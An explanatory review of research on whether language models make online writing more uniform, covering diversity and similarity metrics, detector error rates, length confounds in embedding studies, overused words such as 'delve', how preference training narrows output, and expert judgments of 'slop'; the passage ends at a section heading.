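# Do language models make online writing more alike, and do readers prefer the result?

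## What it means for writing to become more alike, and how it is measured

Homogenisation means that texts by different writers become more similar to one another, so it is a property of a collection of texts. Interest in it grew after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people began to draft and correct their writing with the same few programs. Researchers have since looked for it in short stories, forum comments, petitions, online reviews and university application essays. Their results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things and call them all homogenisation.

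### Language models and how people write with them

A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of existing text, and then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that both stages make the output more uniform. Prediction favours frequent patterns in the training text over rare ones, and training on ratings reduces stylistic variety further. The result is default model prose, which is what a model writes unless someone has trained or carefully instructed it to follow a particular style. On the evidence they review, making the choice of tokens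 more random or giving the model a persona does not restore the lost variety.

Another, simpler reason to expect convergence is that if a hundred million people take their drafts to the same editor, that editor's habits will show up across their writing, even if the advice is good.

Writing is one of the main uses of language models, though it is no longer the most common use of ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines OpenAI's classification of a million consumer requests a month, in which writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. The category includes editing, personal messages, translation, summaries and fiction, and the data exclude business accounts. The number of writing requests may still have grown while their share fell. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion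 people use language models each week.

About two-thirds of these requests ask the program to change text that the user supplies, according to the United Nations University's summary of *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's usage study of September 2025. People can also get this kind of help without opening a chatbot. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) notes that writing assistants are now built into email programs, messaging apps and phone keyboards.

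AI-generated text is text that a model wrote in full. AI-assisted text is human text that a model has edited or partly written. Polishing is a form of assistance in which a person asks a model to improve or correct a text they have already written. The amount of assistance matters to both the text and the writer. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment in which sentence-by-sentence suggestions left quality unchanged, while whole-paragraph suggestions raised quality and productivity but weakened the writers' sense that the text was theirs.

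Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measure the degree of AI involvement with an edit ratio. This is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the word count of the longer version. Replacing three words in a ten-word sentence gives a ratio of 0.3. Unedited human text has a ratio of 0, and they assign AI-generated text a ratio of 1.

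In their measurements, generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and a more even spread of word frequencies. Editing, measured on 273,420 texts, raised the variety only slightly and made the spread less even. These results count against treating edited text as a milder form of generated text on this scale, so a finding about generated text needs a separate test before anyone applies it to edited text.

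### Three separate claims

People who complain that everything on the web now sounds the same tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is homogenisation, which means that texts resemble each other more than they used to. The second is that information density has fallen, so each text has less distinct, relevant content for its length. The third is that readers mind.

None of these implies another. Chemical safety sheets are nearly identical in form but full of information, and they don't need to be lively. A thousand rambling diaries can be very different from one another and still contain little information. Even Sourati and colleagues, who worry about homogenisation, grant that some standardisation makes communication easier, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who write in nonstandard dialects.

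Readers' preferences may not reveal whether writing has become more alike, because a reader normally sees one text at a time. Someone who reads a single polished petition may find it clear and persuasive, but can't tell that four hundred others open the same way. Polished text might well win a blind comparison, a test in which readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them, even if the collection has become badly uniform. Readers may also rate the same text differently when they learn whether a person or a machine wrote it, a change researchers call the label effect.

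### Measuring variety and likeness

Suppose three residents each write a sentence to their local council and ask a model to polish it. The sentences are invented, and the polishing is heavier than usual.

| | As written | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | The bus is late and the bus is full. | We urgently need reliable buses to support our community. |
| Resident 2 | Rats in our park, more rats in our bins. | We urgently need cleaner parks to support our community. |
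| Resident 3 | My school cut music, then my school cut art. | We urgently need better schools to support our community. |

All six sentences have nine words, so length plays no part in what follows.

The type-token ratio measures how varied the vocabulary is within one text. It is the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Each original sentence has six different words out of nine, a ratio of 0.67, while each polished sentence has nine out of nine, a ratio of 1.00. By this measure, every resident's vocabulary became more varied.

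A well-known flaw of the ratio is that it falls as texts get longer, because writers have to reuse words. If Resident 1 sent the same sentence twice, the ratio would drop to 6/18, or 0.33, with no change in vocabulary. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) shows that in very large collections the fall follows a power law. The ratio for a text of L words is proportional to L^(β−1), where β is the exponent in Heaps' law and is below 1 because vocabulary grows more slowly than text. The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, corrects for length by computing the ratio inside a fixed-length window that moves along the text one word at a time, then averaging the results. With a nine-word window, Resident 1's doubled message scores 0.67, the same as the single sentence.

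Both ratios are calculated within a single text. The simplest way to compare texts with each other is to pick a feature and compute its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For example, the original sentences have 27, 30 and 34 letters, which gives a variance of 8.2. The polished ones have 48, 47 and 48, which gives 0.2. The words got longer, and the three residents became almost impossible to tell apart by letter count. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that the variance in writing complexity fell after polishing. Variance is easy to interpret, but it covers only the features researchers choose to measure.

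Pairwise similarity takes in the whole text. It requires turning each text into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and computing the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the crudest version, each number is the count of one word. The three original sentences share no words, so the cosine of every pair is 0. Any two polished sentences share seven words, so the top of the fraction is 7. Each arrow has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 7/(3 × 3), or about 0.78. Polishing raised the mean cosine over all pairs from 0 to 0.78 and cut the residents' joint vocabulary from 18 different words to 13.

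Each text therefore became more varied while the collection became less varied, because the residents now repeat each other instead of themselves. The texts also no longer mention the rats, the crowding on the bus or the music lessons. None of these measures would detect this loss of detail, which is one reason to keep information density separate from homogenisation.

Real texts can also become more alike while each uses a more varied vocabulary. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found that access to an AI writing tool raised petitions' vocabulary diversity, measured by MATTR, by 0.049 and their mean pairwise similarity by 0.056, from a base of 0.240. The generated texts that Shan and colleagues collected scored two standard deviations above human texts in vocabulary diversity.

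Word counts treat "late bus" and "delayed coach" as unrelated. Most studies of pairwise similarity therefore use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model, the encoder, computes for each text so that similar texts get similar numbers. There are many encoders and many other scores, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) notes that the field has no standard method even for vocabulary. It recommends reporting several scores that overlap little with each other: how far a compression program can shrink the collection, how often long runs of words recur, and how much wording each text shares with the others.

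### Detectors and their errors

These measures don't identify which texts a model helped write. For that, researchers use detectors, software that estimates whether, or how heavily, a model wrote or edited a text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others compute perplexity, roughly how improbable the words are according to a language model, and treat very predictable prose as a sign of machine authorship. Both kinds examine only the finished text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows that better software cannot remove all error, because the text alone cannot show who wrote it when a person and a machine could both have produced the same words. People write predictable prose too, especially in a second language. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native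 speakers. Newer tools can do far better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for two commercial detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT.

The remaining errors can distort an estimate of how much text is machine-written. Let p be the true share of machine-written texts, s the fraction of those that the detector catches, and f the fraction of human texts that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is then ps + (1 − p)f. In Schnell's example p is 1%, s is 95% and f is 5%, so out of 10,000 essays the detector flags 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones. The flagged share is 5.9%, although the true share is 1%. Solving the formula for p recovers the true share, (0.059 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, but only if s and f are right for the texts in question, and they often are not. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026),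 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector to flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections and then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any machine text. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Missed texts lower the estimate, and they are harder to count because recent writing of known authorship is harder to find than old human writing. Detectors are also weakest on short texts.

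### When cosine measures length

Mean pairwise cosine is a standard measure of homogenisation online because it needs no detector and takes little enough computation to run on millions of texts. But it has a serious defect, which is that it is also affected by text length. Liu and Shu (2026) documented this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* by re-examining Liu's earlier study of 6.06 million comments on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. The earlier study reported that after December 2022 conservative commenters had turned towards uniformity, with mean cosine 0.0081 above its earlier downward trend, while liberal commenters had moved far less.

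Liu and Shu tested the effect of length by cutting 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which kept the writers and topics the same at every length. With DeBERTa, the encoder from the earlier study, mean cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Length alone therefore produced a difference of 0.064, eight times the reported break. Using a different encoder helps only sometimes. BGE, whose developers trained it to compare sentences, went from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet, another sentence encoder, stayed nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151.

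DeBERTa's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so two comments picked at random have a cosine similarity of 0.924, whatever they are about. Longer comments lie closer to the middle of the cone. When embeddings are scaled to length 1, their mean pairwise cosine similarity is almost exactly the squared length of their average vector, so anything they have in common inflates it. In the Reddit data, a single shared direction supplied 99.9% of the measured homogeneity, so very little of it could reflect what people wrote.

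In r/AskConservatives, comments by right-wing users shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then held steady. Mean cosine fell along with length, which looked like growing diversity. When length stopped falling, mean cosine levelled off too, which looked like a turn towards sameness. To test how much of the result length could explain, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month, and reran the analysis fifty times. This placebo data reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

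The same illusion appeared on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, although answer length there had moved in the opposite direction. On two large technical sites, mean cosine similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release, which many people would have reported as homogenisation. But the placebo rose by more, at 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. Answers had grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other.

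Liu and Shu correct for length by comparing texts only with others of similar length. They sort comments into five bands, divided at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, compute the mean cosine similarity within each band, and average the five results. With DeBERTa, this reduces the difference between the two political groups from 3.96 standard deviations (p = 0.021) to 1.09 (p = 0.26), which is too small to distinguish from chance. They also ask researchers to use encoders trained for sentence similarity and to publish the placebo result next to the main estimate.

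A more familiar remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average embedding from each text's embedding and then rescaling the results to equal length, but this can distort the comparison. Liu and Shu tried it on 293 stories from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received story ideas from a model. Without centring, the assisted stories were more alike than the unassisted ones under all three encoders, as the original experiment had found. With centring and rescaling, they were less alike under all three. Assisted stories lie close to the average, so little is left of their embeddings after the subtraction, and rescaling amplifies the noise in what is left.

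Topic also affects measured similarity, as length does. Comments in different threads became more alike on both forums around each of 30 major political events, because people were discussing the same news, and similarity was back to normal by the sixth week. Once Liu and Shu removed the dominant topic, the comments were no more alike than usual. A rise in cosine similarity after 2022 could therefore come from a busy news year such as 2024.

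Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenisation or diversity with embeddings, and rated ten of them at medium risk or higher for this problem. The ten include six of the 12 studies that compare one period with another, because text length on a platform rarely stays constant. The other four are among the five studies that use encoders, such as DeBERTa, that were not built for comparing texts. None of the 14 studies that made a comparison at a single time with a sentence encoder or a commercial embedding service is at risk. The petition study is one of the ten, and its median petition grew by about half after the writing tool was introduced. Its comparison country does not correct for this, because the tool itself lengthened the petitions.

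Liu and Shu assigned the ratings themselves, and the ratings describe how exposed each study is to the effect of text length, so a study on the list may still be right. The only way to find out is to rerun it with length held constant. Randomised experiments are more reliable, and the result for the assisted stories held even when similarity was measured with DeBERTa. Counting particular words and phrases directly is another safeguard, because it doesn't use embeddings and so avoids this weakness.

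## Stock words and phrases: where they come from and how far they have spread

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

In 2023 and 2024 the verb "delve" became far more common in scientific papers, and many readers took it as a sign that ChatGPT had helped write them. "Delve" is the best-known marker word, meaning a word that became much more common after ChatGPT appeared and that models use more than people do.

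Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024. The abstracts came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The method follows studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic, which compared the deaths that occurred with the number that earlier years would have predicted. For a word, the quantity of interest is p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. The expected share for 2024, q, uses only 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT could already have affected 2023:

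q = p(2022) + 2 × max(p(2022) − p(2021), 0)

The formula starts with the word's share in 2022 and adds the growth from 2021 to 2022 twice, once for each year up to 2024. If the share was falling, the formula keeps it at the 2022 level. Suppose a word appeared in 2% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.5% in 2022. Its expected share in 2024 (q) is 3.5%. If 6% of abstracts that year contain it (p), the excess gap (p − q) is 2.5 percentage points and the excess ratio (p/q) is 1.7.

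The ratio is useful for rare words and the gap for common ones. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in 2024 and "underscores" almost 14 times, while "potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points. Scientific vocabulary also shifts when the subject of research changes. The pandemic year 2021 had 190 excess words, nearly all of them content words such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Nearly all of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words such as "showcasing", which a change of subject does not explain. Two-thirds of the style words were verbs.

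If models caused the whole excess of "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer style words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts of 2024. The lower figure of 10%, which still circulates, comes from their 2024 preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, whose data ended in June of that year.

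The estimated minimum use of language models was about 5% for authors in the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computing papers from China. These gaps may exaggerate the differences in actual use because, as Kobak and colleagues point out, native English speakers might use models just as often but be better at deleting the words that models overuse.

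The 13.5% is also a less secure minimum than it seems, because it includes abstracts whose authors picked up the fashionable words and used them without a model's help. This makes the figure too high, although leaving out abstracts that a model edited without adding any marker word also makes it too low. Such borrowing does happen. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, cites research by Yakura and colleagues in which use of the same words grew by roughly 25 to 50% a year in unscripted conversation and academic talks. Kobak and colleagues expect borrowing to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct use of models, which is plausible for 2024, but their method cannot separate the two.

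### Other kinds of writing, and the years since

Lists of marker words go out of date quickly. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The marker words on published lists spiked around 2024 and then became less common. CHI authors may still be using chatbots, since a list drawn up in 2024 would miss any new words that later models favour.

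The CHI papers also provide little evidence that writing becomes more alike overall as marker words spread. Their vocabulary became more varied. Phrasing shared between papers, the measure closest to homogenisation, did rise, but the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and by 2026 sharing had returned to its historical level. Words grew longer and the prose became harder to read, but these changes also began before these tools were available. Kosch and colleagues conclude that models accelerated a long drift towards denser prose. The findings come from one research community whose reviewers screen every paper, so they are weak evidence about writing that nobody screens.

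Marker words have risen less in news writing than in science, but the rise appears across many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified the words that models overuse in each language. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021 to complete, then compared a 12-token stretch of each ending with what the journalist had written. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. The model always produced its most probable next token, which may exaggerate such gaps, but the ranking of words hardly changed when Juzek allowed less probable tokens.

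Juzek took the 20 most overused content words in each language and tracked how often they appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight. Across all 34 languages, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while that of comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often, fell by 4.5%. In English, the overused words became 25.5% more frequent.

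Results for individual languages ranged from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian. Some of this variation probably comes from changes in which news sites the collection includes, and the data lack the labels needed to correct for them. The average is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one language, but it also depends on the length of the word list, and drops to 9.9% when the list is the top 50 words. Even if the timing fits well, a rise after ChatGPT's release is only a correlation, as Juzek says.

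The overused words often mean the same thing in different languages. Verbs for emphasising or highlighting were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek suggests that English dominates the training data, so a preference learned mainly from English text or English-speaking raters may carry over to words with similar meanings in other languages.

In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared English online news from 2018 and 2024. The later articles contained a higher proportion of words typical of language models. Two measures of vocabulary variety that correct for text length, MATTR (moving-average type-token ratio) and Maas, barely changed. A third, MTLD, which measures how long a passage runs before its words become too repetitive, rose. The researchers conclude that models have influenced news writing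 but that their measurements do not show homogenisation.

That conclusion depends on defining homogenisation as a loss of vocabulary variety. Texts can use a more varied vocabulary and still become more alike, as the three residents' polished sentences did. The study is good evidence that marker words had spread to the news by 2024, but it doesn't show whether articles had grown more alike.

### Sentence patterns

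Complaints about machine prose have moved from words to sentence patterns, especially the habit of denying one thing to assert another. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in papers on natural language processing, the field that studies and builds language models. The phrase occurred about once every 7,500 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and about once every thousand words in 1,821 papers from 2026. The rate was even higher in papers that GPT models wrote from the titles and abstracts of real papers.

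"Rather than" is an ordinary phrase with legitimate uses, so two members of the team labelled a sample of sentences as annoying or legitimate without knowing where each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of those from 2026, though they seldom agreed on which ones. The phrase now occurs so often that, for each of them, about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one annoying use. Two researchers already irritated by the phrase don't represent readers in general, but hiding the source of each sentence helped keep their expectations from biasing the comparison between years. The annoying uses more often rejected a straw man, a position that no competent author would hold.

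*Not X, but When* (2026) reports the same problem in Mandarin, where models use the equivalent of "not X but Y" at a higher rate than human writers do. When models use the phrase, they are also more likely than humans to reject an alternative that the context gave no reason to reject. The second result relies on labels that a language model assigned and the researchers audited.

Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study by Druck and colleagues that compared 10,000 human-written web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine recent models wrote on matching topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, such as "not just", "does not" and "rather than", at about 12 times the human rate.

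Other patterns differ less. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) counts grammatical constructions in samples of 25,000 sentences. Sentences that open with a conjunction, such as "But the observation suits him", occurred 2,076 times in the average model's news text and 939 times in the human text. People used rare constructions more often, such as the clipped opening "As told,", but the counts for that example are small (10 for people and 3.8 for the average model). Lists of three are another common complaint, but it seems to rest on impressions rather than a comparable count.

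### How training produces stock phrasing

A base model has only learned to predict text, and its output is still fairly varied. Developers usually then train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, preference training, people or models standing in for them compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly.

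Raters' preferences can therefore end up in the finished model, including preferences about things nobody asked them to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists long answers and formatting habits among these. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that a preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias, also carries over and reduces variety even if every other part of the training works perfectly. Such a bias would fit a good deal of psychological research, since people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read.

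The argument needs only a few lines of algebra. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to some request. Zhang and colleagues suppose that raters reward an answer for its real quality and also for how probable it already was:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the typicality bias, and it is zero if raters don't care about familiarity. Preference training looks for probabilities that earn a high average reward, but it also charges a penalty for moving away from the base model. The size of the penalty is β. A standard result gives the best solution:

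π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second turns the typicality term into another power of π_ref:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels out. This leaves the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1 whenever α is positive.

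Suppose two equally good openings for a story have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the power is 3. Cubing gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives about 0.77 and 0.23. The first opening was 1.5 times as likely as the second and is now about 3.4 times as likely. The effect is stronger with more options. If one metaphor starts at 0.4 and six others at 0.1 each, the first rises to about 0.91 and the other six share the remaining 0.09. Researchers call this mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value.

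The power of 3 is only an illustration and would require α to be twice β. To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates use probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they do not give the power directly. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and raters may have preferred the more probable one because it was better written. The results are better evidence that raters favor more probable answers than of how strongly they favor them.

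Typicality bias explains sameness better than it explains models' frequent use of "delve". Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes rare choices rarer, and "delve" was rare, as was "emphasize" in the contexts where Juzek's model repeatedly used it. Raters or developers must have rewarded something besides familiarity in such words, perhaps an air of care or sophistication.

Zamaraeva and colleagues have more direct evidence about where "rather than" comes from. Raters in public preference collections favoured answers that contained it, and reward models preferred a sentence with the phrase to the same sentence without it. Telling a model to be honest also made it use the phrase more. They suspect the cause is that raters compare two short answers at a time. A writer who rules something out in a single answer looks careful, and the raters don't see how often such sentences recur in a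 long paper.

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, can also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model through their training. During supervised fine-tuning, one lost 62% of the base model's diversity on average and the other lost 38%. The second version's diversity collapsed later, in preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match, so a loss is not inevitable. Typicality bias is therefore one credible cause among several, and the size of its effect depends on how a company trains its model.

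### Do different companies' models converge?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using different companies' models would do less to keep online writing varied than one might hope, because different models give similar answers. They put 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, to more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

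Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the same family, Qwen, returned an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues say that shared training data or training on other models' output could explain the overlap, but they did not test either explanation.

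Their best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions, they saw two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the second cluster but also find that the river dominates. They had a model label what each answer compared time to. In responses from the original project, the river accounted for 90.2% and the weaver family for only 3.3%. In their own sample of 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% of answers.

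Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

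Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up on using them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The evidence shows that models resemble one another, but without a reliable human sample we can't tell whether they are more alike than people are.

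Models are also only partly alike in the words they overuse, so switching models would change some of the stock vocabulary. Juzek compared rankings of the English words that several models overuse, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 between GPT and Google's Gemini.

Changing the request also helps, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings were much more spread out, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. That fits the earlier finding that personas fail to restore lost variety, at least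 variety of ideas. Few people who want a quick caption will ask for five candidates with probabilities.

### Feedback and avoidance

Models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write with models. It seems natural to expect this loop to make everyone more and more alike, but Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically that it need not. In their model each writer has a preferred style, r, and feels some pressure, λ, to match the style of a shared language model, q. Over time the writer settles at a mixture of the two:

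p = (1 − λ) r + λ q

For example, two writers, Ann and Ben, might mark a contrast with either "but" or "however". Without a language model, Ann uses "however" 10% of the time and Ben 50%. The model uses it 90% of the time. If λ is 0.5, Ann ends up at 50% and Ben at 70%, which halves the difference between them from 40 percentage points to 20.

If the company keeps retraining the model on equal shares of Ann's and Ben's writing, the model drifts down to 30%, the average of what the two prefer, and they settle at 20% and 40%. Retraining has moved the shared norm a long way, but the gap between the writers is still 20 points because the pressure to conform determines it. At λ = 1, they would become identical.

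Personal models that learn partly from their own user's writing can preserve lasting differences between writers. Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people might conform too much. A writer who adopts the common style gains clarity and approval, but other people share in the loss of that writer's distinctive voice. These results are theoretical and rely on simulated writers. They also assume that preferred styles never change. If reading machine prose gradually changed what writers liked, their styles could converge much further.

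Some writers are moving away from language associated with AI. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Geng and Trotta in which the use of several marker words dropped sharply in early 2024, after people had learned to associate them with ChatGPT. Less well-known markers, such as "significant", kept rising. This suggests that publicity mattered, although changes to the models could also have contributed. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches about AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that he now tries to avoid em dashes in case readers think a machine wrote his work.

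Mezeklieva tested what happens to writing when people try to avoid sounding like a model. Each participant edited a news article to make it read as more human, then passed it to the next. They also had to stay ahead of a simulated model that had learned the previous editors' tricks. Participants found changes to make in every planned round, but the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied, while sentence complexity showed no consistent change. This is roughly what one would expect if machine text has the richer vocabulary, as Shan and colleagues measured, because the easiest way to sound unlike a model would then be to use plainer words and repeat them.

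## Low information density: what readers call slop

A text can avoid stock phrases and still waste the reader's time. People call machine text like this "slop", a word shortlisted for Oxford's word of the year in 2024. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what people mean by the word and whether slop can be measured.

### How experts and editors judge slop

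Shaib and colleagues began by asking 19 people to define slop and list its signs. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, and the others in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Only 11 had come across the word in connection with AI. The researchers labelled each idea in the answers, adding labels until no new ideas turned up, and then merged overlapping labels, such as vagueness and low density.

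Irrelevance came up most often, in nine answers. Factual errors and repetition came up seven times each, and low density and wordiness five times each. The final list has seven qualities.

| Group | Quality | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words with little content |
| | Relevance | Content that does not serve the question or purpose |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or misleading claims |
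| | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where readers expect one |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| | Coherence | Poor organisation |
| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or the wrong voice |

Three professional copy-editors then applied the list to news articles, some by journalists and some by models, and to short answers that models had written to search queries. Each editor read 71 articles and 41 answers. All three read 45 of the same articles and 10 of the same answers, so their judgments could be compared. The editors first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the bad passages and labelled their faults.

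The editors tended to highlight the same passages. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of one editor's highlights in the articles overlapped with the other's. But they did not agree on which texts were slop. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, the editors called 36% of texts slop. Two people who applied the label at random at that rate would agree on 54% of texts (0.36² + 0.64²) and have a kappa of zero. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance agreement but handles rare labels better, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21.

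Agreement on low density is higher, with an AC1 of 0.55, mostly because one pair of editors scored 0.94. The other two pairs scored 0.23 and 0.30. The editors in the first pair seldom used the label, so they mostly agreed about texts that neither had marked.

All seven faults predicted that the editors would judge a text to be slop. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor, narrowly ahead of low density and tone. For the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. When Shaib and colleagues analysed the three editors separately, only low density predicted two editors' verdicts, and no fault reliably predicted the third's.

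The study's design partly guarantees these links. Before judging anything, the editors read a guide that described slop as generic, wordy, inaccurate or irrelevant. An editor who had just called an article slop also had a reason to look harder for faults.

Shaib and colleagues gave the same guide to GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The models' verdicts matched the editors' no better than chance, but this doesn't show that models judge worse than people do, since the editors hardly agreed with one another. The clearer result is that the models were lenient, calling only 3% to 8% of texts slop. When GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time, it found something in 80% of articles, close to the editors' 82%, but its highlights covered only about 3% of the characters that the editors had marked. A simple classifier that used only grammatical features did a little better than chance. It would pick out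 the slop from a pair of texts, one slop and one not, about 68% of the time.

### Long, repetitive and uninformative text

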